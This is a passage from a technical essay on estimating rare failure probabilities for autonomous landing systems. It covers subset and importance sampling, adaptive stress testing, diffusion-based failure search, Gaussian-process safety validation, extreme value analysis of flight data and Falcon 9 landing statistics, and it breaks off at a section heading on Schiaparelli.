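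Their own method, subset adaptive importance sampling, found all four. It also moves several sampling distributions towards the failure in steps, but with safeguards against their all ending up in the same place:

- Each distribution contributes its own worst samples to the choice of the next threshold, so one region can't crowd out the others.
- Each sample then goes to the distribution that fits it best, and each distribution shifts its centre and spread to match its samples.
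- The weights divide p by the average of all the sampling densities. A sample far from the distribution that produced it doesn't get an enormous weight if another distribution covers the area.
- If the effective sample size falls below half the number of samples, the method flattens the weights before it updates the distributions.

On the system with four failure regions, the typical error was 4.5% with four distributions and 200 samples from each per step. With only two distributions, it was 34%. An engineer would therefore want at least as many distributions as failure regions, but nobody knows how many failure regions a new controller has.

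Helal and Elvira also show that a method can be badly wrong without an obvious sign. On a simple problem with 80 inputs and an f of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, a version of subset simulation that uses a single sampling distribution in place of Markov chains returned 5.6 × 10⁻¹², about 40 million times too low. Its coefficient of variation was 50%, which does not suggest an error that large. Their own method returned 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. They could detect the error because their test functions run fast enough for 10 billion plain samples. A flight simulator is seldom fast enough for such a check, and they did not test their method on one. "Searching for failures and mapping where they occur" describes other ways to look for unknown regions, including learned ones.

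The stepwise methods don't work at all for failures that come without warning. For example, a controller might fail whenever its sensor ices up, which happens once in 10,000 landings, and almost never otherwise. Reaching an intermediate crab angle doesn't bring a rollout any closer to icing. In 95% of runs, the first 500 rollouts include no icing, and the estimate will usually miss most or all of the 10⁻⁴ failure probability that icing causes. If one of the 500 does include icing, the estimate is about 2 × 10⁻³, 20 times too high.

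Suppose the engineers have repaired the icing fault, so that the controller now fails only rarely in icing. If the remaining failures build up gradually, a separate subset simulation with icing switched on for every rollout can estimate a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ with five levels. This takes about 2,500 rollouts, instead of the 300,000 that the zero-failure bound requires.

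## Searching for failures and mapping where they occur

Subset simulation starts from random rollouts, so it can miss a failure region that none of them comes near. In a search, an engineer or an algorithm uses earlier results to choose the next conditions to test, and can try combinations that random draws would hardly ever produce.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, distinguish three tasks:

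- finding any conditions that make the system fail, known as falsification,
- finding the most likely failure, the one whose conditions have the highest density p(x), and
- estimating the failure probability f.

Someone who has estimated f well usually has examples of failures and can pick out the likeliest. The reverse doesn't hold.

### Why a search gives no failure rate

Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images, and it failed in 571 of 999 tests. This 57% failure rate is about a hundred times their estimate of the network's failure probability, 0.58%, because their search method placed many of the tests where it predicted failures.

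The probability density of the most likely failure is not a failure rate. If a landing involves 100 independent gusts, each with a standard normal distribution, even a perfectly calm landing has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰. Lipkis and Agogino warn that people can easily mistake such small numbers for evidence of very low risk.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Random rollouts enter every failure region in proportion to its probability, which is why a clean test puts a bound on f. But 10,000 tests around one suspected weakness provide no evidence about a different one. A bound requires known coverage. Suppose the tests are independent draws from a fixed density q, and p is nowhere more than w times as large as q. Then

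$$f=\int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx\;\le\; w\int I(x)\,q(x)\,dx$$

and after n tests without a failure, the last integral is below 3/n at 95% confidence, so f is below 3w/n. Drawing one test in 20 from the operating distribution keeps w at 20 or less. With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is then 0.6%, exactly what the 500 or so ordinary rollouts among them would give by themselves. The other 9,500 may be much better at finding failures, but they don't improve this guarantee.

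Spreading tests evenly is another form of coverage. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends this for learned controllers that almost never fail, if the most difficult tasks have exposed no failures. Each new test is then placed far from the earlier ones. If tests are a tenth of the range apart in every condition, at least one will fall inside any failure region that is at least that wide in each direction. This takes 100 tests for two conditions and 10 billion for ten. The tests can still miss a narrower region, and the conditions in that region may be likely to occur.

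### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A prominent early application was to a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning replaces the random number generator and chooses the gusts and sensor errors. At each time step it receives the reward log p(xₜ), where xₜ is the disturbance it has chosen, so less probable disturbances earn a lower reward. At the end it receives a bonus if the system has failed, or otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance to failure.

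The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability density, so the adversary gets the highest reward by causing a failure with the most probable disturbances it can find. If gusts are normally distributed, a gust of z standard deviations lowers the sum by z²/2 compared with calm air. If a failure requires a total push of 10 standard deviations, a single gust of that size lowers the sum by 50, whereas ten gusts of one standard deviation lower it by 5 altogether. Training therefore tends to produce a steady push from one side.

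An adversary can also be useful without being rewarded for choosing likely disturbances. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), researchers trained a landing controller under random disturbances, froze it, and let an adversary choose disturbances within the same bounds. The adversary found sequences that made the landings significantly less precise. Further training against the adversary made the controller more robust. But the bounds limit only the size of the disturbances, so the experiment does not show how often such sequences would occur.

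With enough training, adaptive stress testing tends to return minor variations of a single failure. In 2023, Lipkis and Agogino trained an adversary from many starting positions instead of one so that it could learn different failures. They then sampled new rollouts around the adversary's choices and reweighted the results to match the operating distribution, as in importance sampling.

The test was a simplified landing. An aircraft approaches the runway slightly off the centreline, ten random sideways gusts push it, and it fails if it ends up too far to either side. The aircraft has no working controller, so the exact failure probability f is easy to calculate and equals 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million weighted rollouts, the estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard deviation of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

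Plain simulation would need about 2.5 trillion rollouts for each failure, so this is a huge saving. Subset simulation would probably need far fewer rollouts still. With 500 per level, it would take about 5,900 in total, and its formula gives a coefficient of variation of 47% if the rollouts are independent, compared with the 42% that Lipkis and Agogino report. Even if similarity between rollouts in the same chain tripled the number needed, subset simulation would take several hundred times fewer rollouts than their method. The toy problem suits subset simulation, though, because the aircraft drifts steadily towards the limit.

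Lipkis and Agogino also found that an adversary with too little training consistently leads to estimates that are too low. Someone who stops training early would therefore believe the aircraft is safer than it is.

### Estimating the logarithm of f

In 2025, Lipkis and Agogino, in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, replaced the weighting with a Markov chain. The adversary supplies a likely failure as the starting point, and the chain moves from one failure to another in proportion to p. Samples of failures alone don't reveal f, so a second set of chains bridges the gap between ordinary rollouts and failures:

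$$q_\theta(x)=p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\,d(x)}{\ln\theta}\right),\qquad 0<\theta<1$$

Here d(x) is the closest distance to failure during the rollout and β is a scaling constant. When θ is near 0, the exponential is close to 1 and q_θ is almost the operating distribution. When θ is near 1, the exponential vanishes unless d is zero, so only failures remain. The total area under q_θ falls from 1 to f along the way. Adding up the relative change at every θ gives

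$$\ln f=-\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\beta\,d(x)}{\theta\,(\ln\theta)^2}\right]$$

where θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and x comes from a chain run at that θ.

They tried this on a drone whose altitude wanders at random, again without effective control. The true f was 9.9 × 10⁻¹². About 10 million trials gave an estimate of 8.6 × 10⁻¹², with a standard error of a factor of 1.8 either way. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates of ln f were too high by about 0.7 standard errors on average, which errs on the side of caution.

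The other example is a working controller with a deliberate bug. A hovering drone should correct its position whenever it drifts from the centre, but a sign error switches the correction off along two narrow diagonal strips. The adversary found the strips after about 10,000 training runs, whereas 10 million plain rollouts produced no failure.

Those clean rollouts put f below 3 × 10⁻⁷, so this drone would pass a requirement of 10⁻⁶. I think the bug is still worth finding, because the simulator draws each disturbance independently, but real wind can push in one direction for several seconds. A drone in one of the strips would then keep drifting, and the real f could be far higher.

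### Generating varied failures

A diffusion model can produce many different failures. This is the type of neural network behind many image generators, and it learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by practising the removal of noise from examples. Here the sample is a whole sequence of gusts or sensor errors. No failures are available at the start, so Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, worked towards them in steps:

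1. Simulate a batch of random disturbance sequences and record how close each came to failure.
2. Train the diffusion model to generate sequences for a requested distance from failure.
3. Generate sequences closer to failure than the current threshold, simulate them, and move the threshold to a value that a fixed share of them reach.
4. Retrain on all the sequences beyond the previous threshold, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

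The thresholds are similar to those in subset simulation, but the model can generate samples in separate regions without crossing the safe conditions between them.

Delecki and colleagues tested their diffusion method on five problems, one of which is a simplified lunar lander with errors in its measured position and orientation, 400 random numbers in all. The lander fails if it lands outside the pad. Two billion plain rollouts, which took 520 days of computing, gave an estimated failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. The diffusion method was limited to 100,000 rollouts, in which plain simulation would produce 0.06 failures on average. They report that, across the test problems, their method represented the distribution of failures better than adaptive stress testing did.

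*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to random starting states for a simulated car crossing an intersection. In the rarest of its four scenarios, 707 million plain simulations produced 1,028 collisions. Training the diffusion model for that scenario took 16 hours on one graphics card.

Measuring coverage, or how much of the true range of failures the generated ones span, required a reference set of failures from plain simulations. For a new landing controller with an f near 10⁻⁶, engineers would want the diffusion model because building such a set would take too many simulations. They would then have no direct way of knowing which failures the model had missed.

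*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) searches for failures in commercial driving software by adding errors to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. A thousand generated failures look the same whether the failure rate f is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹, so estimating f again requires weights. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that steering a diffusion model towards predicted failures amounts to importance sampling, which provides a basis for such weights.

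### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues mapped the conditions that lead to failure and calculated f from the map. Their surrogate model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each test makes functions that disagree with its result less probable. At an untested point, the model gives a prediction and a standard deviation that is larger far from previous tests. Because the results are pass or fail, a logistic curve converts the model's output into a number g(x) between 0 and 1, the predicted chance of failure.

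Each round adds three tests, one chosen by each of these rules:

- Explore where the model's standard deviation is large.
- Refine the boundary where g is close to 0.5, by maximizing g(1 − g) plus a tenth of the standard deviation.
- Sample at random from p, but only where g plus a tenth of the standard deviation is at least 0.5, so that the test probably fails.

The first two rules also favour conditions that are likely under p. This preference fades over the rounds, so the search eventually reaches unlikely conditions too. After each round, the algorithm refits the model to all the results.

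For a deterministic system, which always gives the same result under the same conditions, they then lay a grid of 500 × 500 points over the two test conditions. They count every point with g ≥ 0.5 as a failure, and estimate f as those points' share of the total probability:

$$\hat f=\frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)\ge 0.5]}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

They compared the three rules with four simpler ways of choosing 999 tests, on mathematical problems with a known f. All five used the same Gaussian process. The table shows the relative error in f:

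| Choice of tests | One failure region | Two square regions | Three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube (evenly spread, random) | 45% | 24% | 10.5% |
| Sobol sequence (evenly spread, fixed) | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Regular grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Three rules | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

In the problem with one region, the map from the regular grid was correct over 99.3% of the area, but the estimate of f was off by 58%. The value of f depends mostly on the part of the boundary near likely conditions, and an evenly spaced design places few tests there.

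They also tried the rules separately on the two squares, with 90 tests and five repetitions. Boundary refinement alone gave an f with an error of 94%, even though 41% of its tests found failures. It had probably concentrated on the edge of one square and missed the other. Exploration alone had an error of 4.4%, and all three rules together had an error of 3.6%. With only five repetitions, that difference could be due to chance. Adding boundary refinement to exploration raised the error to 18%, so the accuracy here seems to have come mostly from exploration.

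### The runway detector

The main application was a prototype runway detector, a network that marks the runway's corners and outline in images from a forward-facing camera. An autonomous aircraft can use these marks to estimate its position during landing. Xwing, an autonomous aircraft company, funded the study.

Moss and colleagues generated the images in the flight simulator X-Plane and varied two conditions. The approach angle ranged from 1° to 7°, normally distributed around 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°. The distance to the runway ranged from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and short distances were sampled more often. A test failed if the network did not detect the runway.

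The 571 failures in 999 tests lay in several separate regions. Many occurred under fairly likely conditions, and these are the most useful to repair first. The estimate of the failure probability f settled after just over 400 tests and ended at 5.8 × 10⁻³. At that rate, one would expect about six failures in 999 random images.

Nobody knows the true f of this network, so the accuracy of the estimate is unknown. As with subset simulation, the estimate may be steady and still have missed a failure region. Checking the estimate with a coefficient of variation of 10% would take about 17,000 random images. That seems feasible in a flight simulator and would have been a good addition to the study.

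The 5.8 × 10⁻³ is the probability of a missed detection in one image, not of a failed landing, so it can't be compared with a touchdown limit of 10⁻⁶. If an approach produced 100 images and the misses were independent, 44% of approaches would include at least one miss. But successive images resemble each other, so most approaches might have no misses while another loses the runway for several seconds. Whether the aircraft then lands safely depends on its other sensors and on whether it detects the loss ("Combining tests and in-flight monitoring in one safety argument" covers monitors for this purpose).

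The map also leaves out weather, time of day, bank angle and differences between runways, which Moss and colleagues suggest adding. A grid with 500 values for each of six conditions would have 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points, so calculating f would require a different method. Fitting the Gaussian process to ten times as many tests also takes about 1,000 times as long.

They point out that the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of angles and distances, which engineers could learn from flight data. They propose checking the simulator by flying some of the safe test points in a real aircraft. In 2023, engineers were already using the method, alongside conventional software procedures, to supplement the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

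### From a failure map to a posterior

Counting every point with g ≥ 0.5 as a failure and every other point as a pass discards the map's uncertainty. The Gaussian process starts with a failure chance of 0.5 everywhere, and its predictions stay close to that far from any test. Suppose an untested corner of the map has a probability of 10⁻³ under p and a predicted failure chance of 0.4. The 0.5 cutoff counts the whole corner as a pass, so if the rest of the map gives an f of 10⁻⁵, the final estimate is also 10⁻⁵. Averaging the predicted chances instead would give about 4 × 10⁻⁴.

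A posterior for f would preserve this uncertainty:

1. Draw a complete function from the fitted Gaussian process, with values for all grid points at once.
2. Apply the 0.5 cut to this function and add up the probability of the failing points. The sum is one possible value of f.
3. Repeat this a thousand times. The thousand values approximate the posterior.

Drawing whole functions matters because neighbouring points tend to fail together. If the doubtful corner fails either completely or not at all, 40% of the draws add 10⁻³ to f and the rest add nothing. If the corner has 1,000 equally probable points and each is drawn separately, about 400 fail every time. They always add about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to f, which makes f look far more certain than it is.

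*Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) assumes that the simulator is a draw from a Gaussian process and derives credible intervals from that assumption, which are ranges that contain f with a stated posterior probability. One of its examples is a tsunami model in which failure depends on the maximum wave height.

When f is very small, its estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption, as it does with a Beta prior. If an engineer assumes a failure chance of one half in untested conditions, the posterior mean can't fall below 10⁻⁶ until the tests have settled the outcome in conditions that make up all but about 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the probability. If only the crosswind varies and it follows a normal distribution, this means testing out to 4.75 standard deviations on both sides, which takes few tests, but a great many are needed when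 ten conditions vary. The engineer can assume a lower failure chance, but must then justify it.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a Gaussian process as a surrogate to guide importance sampling. The surrogate predicts how far the system is from its failure limit, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. Errors in the surrogate make the failure probability estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the weighted failures come from actual rollouts and the sampling can reach every failure region.

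### Worst-case analysis of a crosswind landing

Control engineers can also calculate a bound on the outcome for a whole set of disturbances. *Finite Horizon Touchdown Analysis of Autolanded Aircraft under Crosswind* (Biertümpfel and Pfifer, 2021) does this for a model of a large twin-engine airliner, from a height of 300 m to touchdown. The crosswind reached 25 knots near the ground, combined with either a 10-knot tailwind or a 30-knot headwind.

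They first replaced the sideways motion of the aircraft with linear equations along a reference approach. They then added an uncertainty set wide enough to include the behaviour of 200 approaches with different masses, balances, temperatures and runways. The turbulence could be any signal d with limited energy, after a filter had given it a realistic mix of slow and fast gusts. For each touchdown quantity e, such as the distance from the centreline, they looked for the smallest γ with

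$$|e(T)|<\gamma\,\|d\|$$

for every such signal and every aircraft in the set, where T is the moment of touchdown and ‖d‖ is the square root of the signal's energy. To test one value of γ, they integrated a differential equation over the approach, with its value fixed at touchdown. If a solution exists throughout, γ is a valid bound. They then compared the bounds with 10,000 random landings in each wind, simulated with the full nonlinear model:

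| Quantity at touchdown | Tailwind: bound | Tailwind: worst of 10,000 | Headwind: bound | Headwind: worst of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank angle | 11.29° | 11.27° | 11.01° | 10.72° |
| Distance from centreline | 11.4 m | 8.4 m | 14.5 m | 13.4 m |
| Sideslip of landing gear | 17.2° | 11.1° | 17.6° | 16.4° |

The bounds took 46 minutes to calculate and the simulations took 320 minutes, so an engineer could check a design change much faster with the bounds. But the guarantee applies only to the linear equations. In the tailwind, the worst simulated bank angle came within 0.02° of the bound, and the bank angle might well exceed the bound in a longer simulation with the nonlinear model.

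The bounds do not come with probabilities. A random landing has about a one in 10,000 chance of being worse than the worst of 10,000 earlier ones, whereas a landing as bad as the bound might occur once in a million landings or never. Limiting f also requires the probability of meeting conditions outside the set. If every landing in the set is safe, f is at most that probability. Under the crosswind distribution that Mumm and colleagues took from the European rules, about 6% of landings would meet more than 25 knots of crosswind. The analysis therefore could not bound f below about 6% unless the operator forbade automatic landings in stronger crosswinds. Even then, a bound of 10⁻⁶ would require evidence that turbulence exceeds the assumed energy in fewer than one landing in a million.

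## What records of real landings add

Flight records can show how often real winds and landings go beyond what a simulator assumes. Airliners record their speed, position and acceleration throughout every flight, and the law requires commercial operators to monitor these data. Real landings also include whatever hazards the simulator lacks. But engineers can't arrange three million real landings, so they have to learn more from each one than whether it passed or failed.

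### Measuring the margin

Suppose an automatic system touches down 423 m past the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 84 m. EASA's far limit of 823 m is then about 4.75 standard deviations beyond the mean. If touchdown distances are normally distributed, one landing in a million would be past that limit.

An engineer with records of only 100 landings has to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the estimated margin z, counted in standard deviations, has a standard error of about

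$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac{z^2}{2}\right)}$$

which is 0.35 here. The 95% interval for the margin runs from 4.06 to 5.44 standard deviations, so the probability of landing too long is between 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Counted as passes, the same 100 landings would bound it at only 3%.

Measuring the distances has lowered the upper limit more than a thousandfold. This improvement depends entirely on assuming that the normal distribution still holds at 823 m, and probably none of the 100 landings came close to that distance.

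### A heavier tail

Engineers often fit a normal distribution to the touchdown points from certification simulations. The Student t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom sets how heavy they are. The table compares the two, with 5 degrees of freedom and the same mean and variance:

| Distance beyond the mean, on one side | Normal | Student t |
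|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.18% |
| 4.75 | 0.0001% | 0.08% |

The normal and Student t distributions are almost the same at two standard deviations. At 4.75 standard deviations, one landing in a million would exceed the limit under the normal distribution, compared with about 8 in 10,000 under the Student t.

A record of 100 landings is often too short to show which distribution is right. Even if the Student t is right, only 8% of such records contain a landing past the limit, and more than half contain none beyond three standard deviations on that side. A statistical test that uses all 100 distances does better, but it still often misses the difference.

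Real landing data give little reason to expect landing variables to follow a normal distribution. *An Application of D-vine Regression for the Identification of Risky Flights* (2022) fits distributions to nine variables from recorded landings, and the normal distribution was the best choice for only one. Several of the others are skewed or heavy-tailed. *Using Subset Simulation to Quantify Stakeholder Contribution to Runway Overrun* (Drees, Wang and Holzapfel, 2014) compares candidate distributions for touchdown distance. A gamma distribution fitted best, while the normal came tenth and underestimated the number of long landings. The flight data were artificial, however, so the comparison illustrates the problem but does not show how large it is for an actual airline.

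A cautious engineer can widen the fitted normal distribution until its tails lie above those of the data, but the widened distribution may still underestimate the probability of landings longer than any in the record.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory provides a principled way to extend a tail. It ignores ordinary landings, which contain little information about extremes, and fits a curve only to the values above a high threshold u. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

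$$P(X>u+y\mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The theorem behind this resembles the central limit theorem, which makes sums of many independent quantities approximately normal. The scale β sets how fast the tail falls at first. The shape parameter ξ matters more for rare failures:

- If ξ is negative, the tail stops at a finite value, and anything beyond it is impossible.
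- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β), an exponential tail.
- If ξ is positive, the tail falls only as a power of y. The Student t with 5 degrees of freedom has a ξ of 0.2.

Multiplying the formula by the share of landings above u gives the probability of exceeding any higher limit.

Raising the threshold u makes the approximation more likely to hold but leaves fewer landings from which to estimate ξ and β.

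Suppose 500 of 10,000 recorded landings exceed the threshold, and the best fit has ξ = 0 and gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ of breaking the limit. With a flat prior, the posterior for ξ has a standard deviation of about 1/√500, or 0.045, so ξ is between −0.09 and 0.09 with a probability of about 95%. With β adjusted to fit the same data, the probability of breaking the limit is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at ξ = 0.09 and below 10⁻¹² at ξ = −0.09.

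The posterior mean is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, because heavy tails raise it far more than light tails lower it. With 2,000 landings, 100 of them above the threshold, ξ ranges from about −0.2 to 0.2. The upper end of the estimate rises to 7 × 10⁻⁵, and the lower end is zero because the fitted tail ends before the limit.

### Half a million landings without an overrun

Gissibl, Klüppelberg and Mager (2016), in *Big Data*, applied this theory to about 500,000 airline flights, most of them between February 2013 and February 2015. They wanted to estimate the probability of a runway overrun, in which the aircraft fails to stop before the end of the runway, though the data contained none.

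To measure the danger of a landing, they calculated the deceleration the aircraft would need at each moment to stop on the runway, then took the largest value. An overrun happens when this value exceeds the physically possible maximum, which they set at 0.54 g on a dry runway and 0.33 g on a wet one (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity).

They grouped the landings by aircraft type (11 types), runway length (5 ranges) and whether the runway was dry or wet. For each group, an algorithm tried thresholds that left between 2% and 20% of the landings above them, and chose the one with the smallest estimated prediction error. The combined probability of an overrun was 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ on a dry runway and 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ on a wet one.

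At the dry rate, half a million landings would contain 0.19 overruns on average, so one would expect a record with none. Even at ten times that rate, the chance of no overruns would be 16%, so such a record would not be very surprising.

Gissibl and colleagues give no intervals for the two probabilities, and their method hides some of the uncertainty by setting ξ to exactly zero wherever a test could not distinguish it from zero. In the example with 500 exceedances, such a test would accept zero for almost any estimate between −0.09 and 0.09, even though a ξ of 0.09 makes the failure 15 times as likely as a ξ of zero.

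Two groups of landings account for most of the dry-runway estimate. One consists of Boeing 737-500s on runways between 3,500 and 4,000 m long. This is strange because a small airliner has plenty of room there. Perhaps the pilots braked late because they had the space, or perhaps a few unusual landings dominated the fit.

The Flight Safety Foundation relays a warning that extreme outliers in flight data are suspect and need individual checking. A faulty reading left in the data can make extreme landings look more common than they are, but an analyst who deletes every odd value may also delete real extreme landings, which matter most.

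The results also mostly describe human pilots, who fly most airline landings by hand and tend to touch down farther along when more runway is spare. In a relationship that Drees and colleagues use, the average touchdown is 1,425 feet (434 m) past the threshold when a tenth of the runway is spare, and 2,000 feet (610 m) when more than 55% is. For an automatic system that aims for the same point on every runway, the distribution of landings would have a different tail.

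### Flight data in a physical model

Extrapolation uses no physics, so it cannot account for how braking changes with weight or wind. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich get the distributions of the contributing factors from flight data, then use the equations of motion to calculate what happens when several of those factors are bad at once.

In *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation*, Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues used a landing model with twelve factors, including headwind, landing mass, touchdown point, approach speed and the delay before braking. The model calculates the stop margin, the length of runway left when the aircraft has stopped. A negative margin means an overrun, and subset simulation estimates how often that happens.

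Factors recorded in real landings tend to vary together. Suppose a fast approach and a late touchdown each occur once in a thousand landings. If they were independent, they would occur together once in a million landings. If a tenth of the fast approaches also end in a late touchdown, they occur together once in 10,000. Höhndorf and colleagues described such links with copulas, functions that join the separate distributions of several quantities into one joint distribution. They built the joint distribution of twelve factors from 66 two-way copulas, as many as there are pairs of factors.

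For one flap setting on a dry runway, the estimated overrun probability was around 10⁻⁶. Including the links between factors raised the estimate and made the results of repeated runs vary more. The researchers could not explain the larger variation, and without a known true value they could not tell whether the estimate had improved. The version with the links seems more believable, since accidents usually involve several things going wrong together. But modelling those links with a copula fitted to ordinary landings is also an extrapolation, because few landings show how the factors behave when two are extreme.

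### Landings above 1.8 g

A thesis by Widodo applies the same approach to hard landings, which it defines as those with a vertical acceleration above 1.8 g at touchdown. The data came from 4,204 Boeing 747 flights at Minneapolis–Saint Paul airport. Widodo modelled the aircraft as a rigid body, checked the model against the recorded accelerations, and ran subset simulation ten times. The runs gave very similar estimates of the probability, about 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, or one landing in 3.3 million.

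The 4,204 flights are too few to confirm this, since at that rate they would contain 0.001 hard landings on average. Records from a whole fleet could be enough. If the estimate is right, an airline with 100,000 landings by the same aircraft type should find none above 1.8 g, and even one or two would be strong evidence against it.

Indirect evidence suggests that Widodo's estimate of the probability of a landing above 1.8 g is too low. Jeon and Kim (2024), in *Research on Statistical Analysis of Vertical Acceleration Events during Aircraft Landing*, attribute 13% of all accidents to hard landings. Airlines worldwide have had roughly two accidents per million flights in recent years, so there are about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ hard-landing accidents per flight, almost the same as Widodo's estimate. But according to the online encyclopedia Küre Ansiklopedi, 1.8 g is roughly the level at which a 747's landing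 counts as hard and the aircraft needs an inspection. If most such landings lead to an inspection and no accident, they should be far more common than hard-landing accidents.

The comparison is rough because it mixes aircraft types. The encyclopedia's threshold for a hard landing in an Airbus A320 is 2.6 g, so a count of hard landings across a mixed fleet would not test the 1.8 g figure.

Suppose a fleet's records showed that one 747 landing in 10,000 exceeded 1.8 g. The estimate would then be about 300 times too low, even though the ten runs agreed, because they all used the same model and input distributions. The error might lie in the tails of those distributions or in links between the factors that the model omits. Smoothing the sensor data, as Widodo did, may also have flattened some brief peaks at touchdown. If the model were this wrong at 1.8 g, where engineers can check it against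 records, they would have little reason to trust it at the higher loads that break landing gear.

### Falcon 9 boosters

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket has the best-known service record of any pilotless automatic landing system. Its first stage, the booster, returns after each launch and uses its engines to land upright, usually on a ship. On 28 August 2024, a booster tipped over and exploded on landing, ending a streak of 267 successful landings, according to Spaceflight Now (2024). CBS News' *SpaceX launches 21 Starlink satellites, but rocket's first stage crashes* gives the same number, while SpaceNews counts 268. The previous failure was in February 2021.

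The streak alone bounds the failure probability f only at about 1.1%. A streak is also a sample biased toward success, because whoever selects it leaves out the failures at both ends. If we include the landing that ended the streak and start from a uniform prior, the 95% upper limit on f is 1.75%.

The record has grown quickly since then. *SpaceX launches second Falcon 9 rocket to return to a landing* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) counts the landing of 19 February 2026 as SpaceX's 573rd. *SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket launches 27 Starlink satellites, lands on ship* (Wall, 2026) reports the year's 103rd Falcon 9 launch on 6 September. A video caption reposted on a forum, *Blastoff! SpaceX launches Starlink satellites on 116th Falcon 9 flight of 2026* (SunkenCiv, 2026), dates the 116th to 23 October. If the launches were evenly spread over the year and nearly every booster landed, SpaceX had made about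 670 landings by that date.

Whether a landing failed can depend on the definition of failure. In March 2025, a booster touched down on its ship, caught fire at the base and tipped over after a damaged leg failed. *SpaceX launches 21 Starlink satellites to orbit, loses Falcon 9 booster* quotes the company calling this a "successful landing". SpaceX lost the booster even though it may well have met every limit at touchdown.

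IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025. Adding the 116 in 2026 and the 268 landings up to August 2024 gives 549, which leaves out the last four months of 2024. If all these boosters attempted a landing and the only losses were those of August 2024 and March 2025, the 95% upper limit on f is about 1.1%. Counting the March landing as a success lowers it to 0.9%. It took twice as many landings to bring the limit back to its value for the streak alone. At the 2025 launch rate, lowering it to 10⁻⁶ would take about 18,000 years without a failure.

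### One population or several

These calculations treat every landing as a draw from the same distribution with the same f, but boosters age. The one lost in August 2024 was on its 23rd flight, more than any other booster had flown at the time. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Watch SpaceX set new rocket reuse record with 35th launch* that another had launched and landed 35 times by June 2026. The failure of February 2021 also involved wear. According to SpaceNews, fatigue had opened a hole in an engine cover, and hot exhaust damaged the engine during the ascent. The landing software may therefore have worked correctly.

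Two worn boosters are weak evidence that f rises with use, and the one that burned in March 2025 was only on its fifth flight. But the average would not show such a trend. If one landing in ten during the streak involved a heavily used booster, only about 27 of the 267 successes are direct evidence about such boosters, and the bound on f for them is roughly 10%.

The same problem is worse for a new design. SpaceX's larger rocket, Starship, has a booster that returns to the launch tower, where mechanical arms catch it. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster explosion foils unprecedented maneuver* (2026) reports that the company had caught three boosters before it first tried to catch an upgraded version in November 2026, and that the upgraded booster ended up in the Gulf of Mexico. Even if the booster had not changed, three successes and a uniform prior would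 give only an 80% chance that the next catch succeeds.

The upgrade may not have caused the loss. IBTimes UK reports that a low-fuel alarm cut short the burn that turns the booster back towards the launch site. The guidance system then aborted the tower catch and steered the booster offshore. The attempt counts as a failed catch, but the diversion resembles an airliner's go-around and probably protected the launch site.

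An engineer can give landings of an older version less weight, for example by counting 267 of them as 27 landings of the new one. Discarding the old record after every change would leave almost no data. The choice of weight is a matter of judgement, and Littlewood and Strigini's objection that there is no accepted measure of resemblance applies to it too.

Public reports give only the numbers of landings and losses, but SpaceX presumably also knows how far from the centre of the deck each booster came down and how hard it landed. By comparing these measurements across booster ages and software versions, its engineers could notice a worsening trend before another booster is lost.

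## Accidents that the simulations had left out

Landing records show how often landings go wrong, while an accident investigation shows what went wrong in one landing and sometimes why the simulations hadn't predicted it. When it does explain this, the reason is some kind of model error, a difference between the real world and the simulator or its operating distribution. The operating distribution may omit a condition or cover too little of its range. A simulated sensor may behave differently from the real one. Or the engineers may change the software, the hardware or the destination after most of the testing.

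### Schiaparelli

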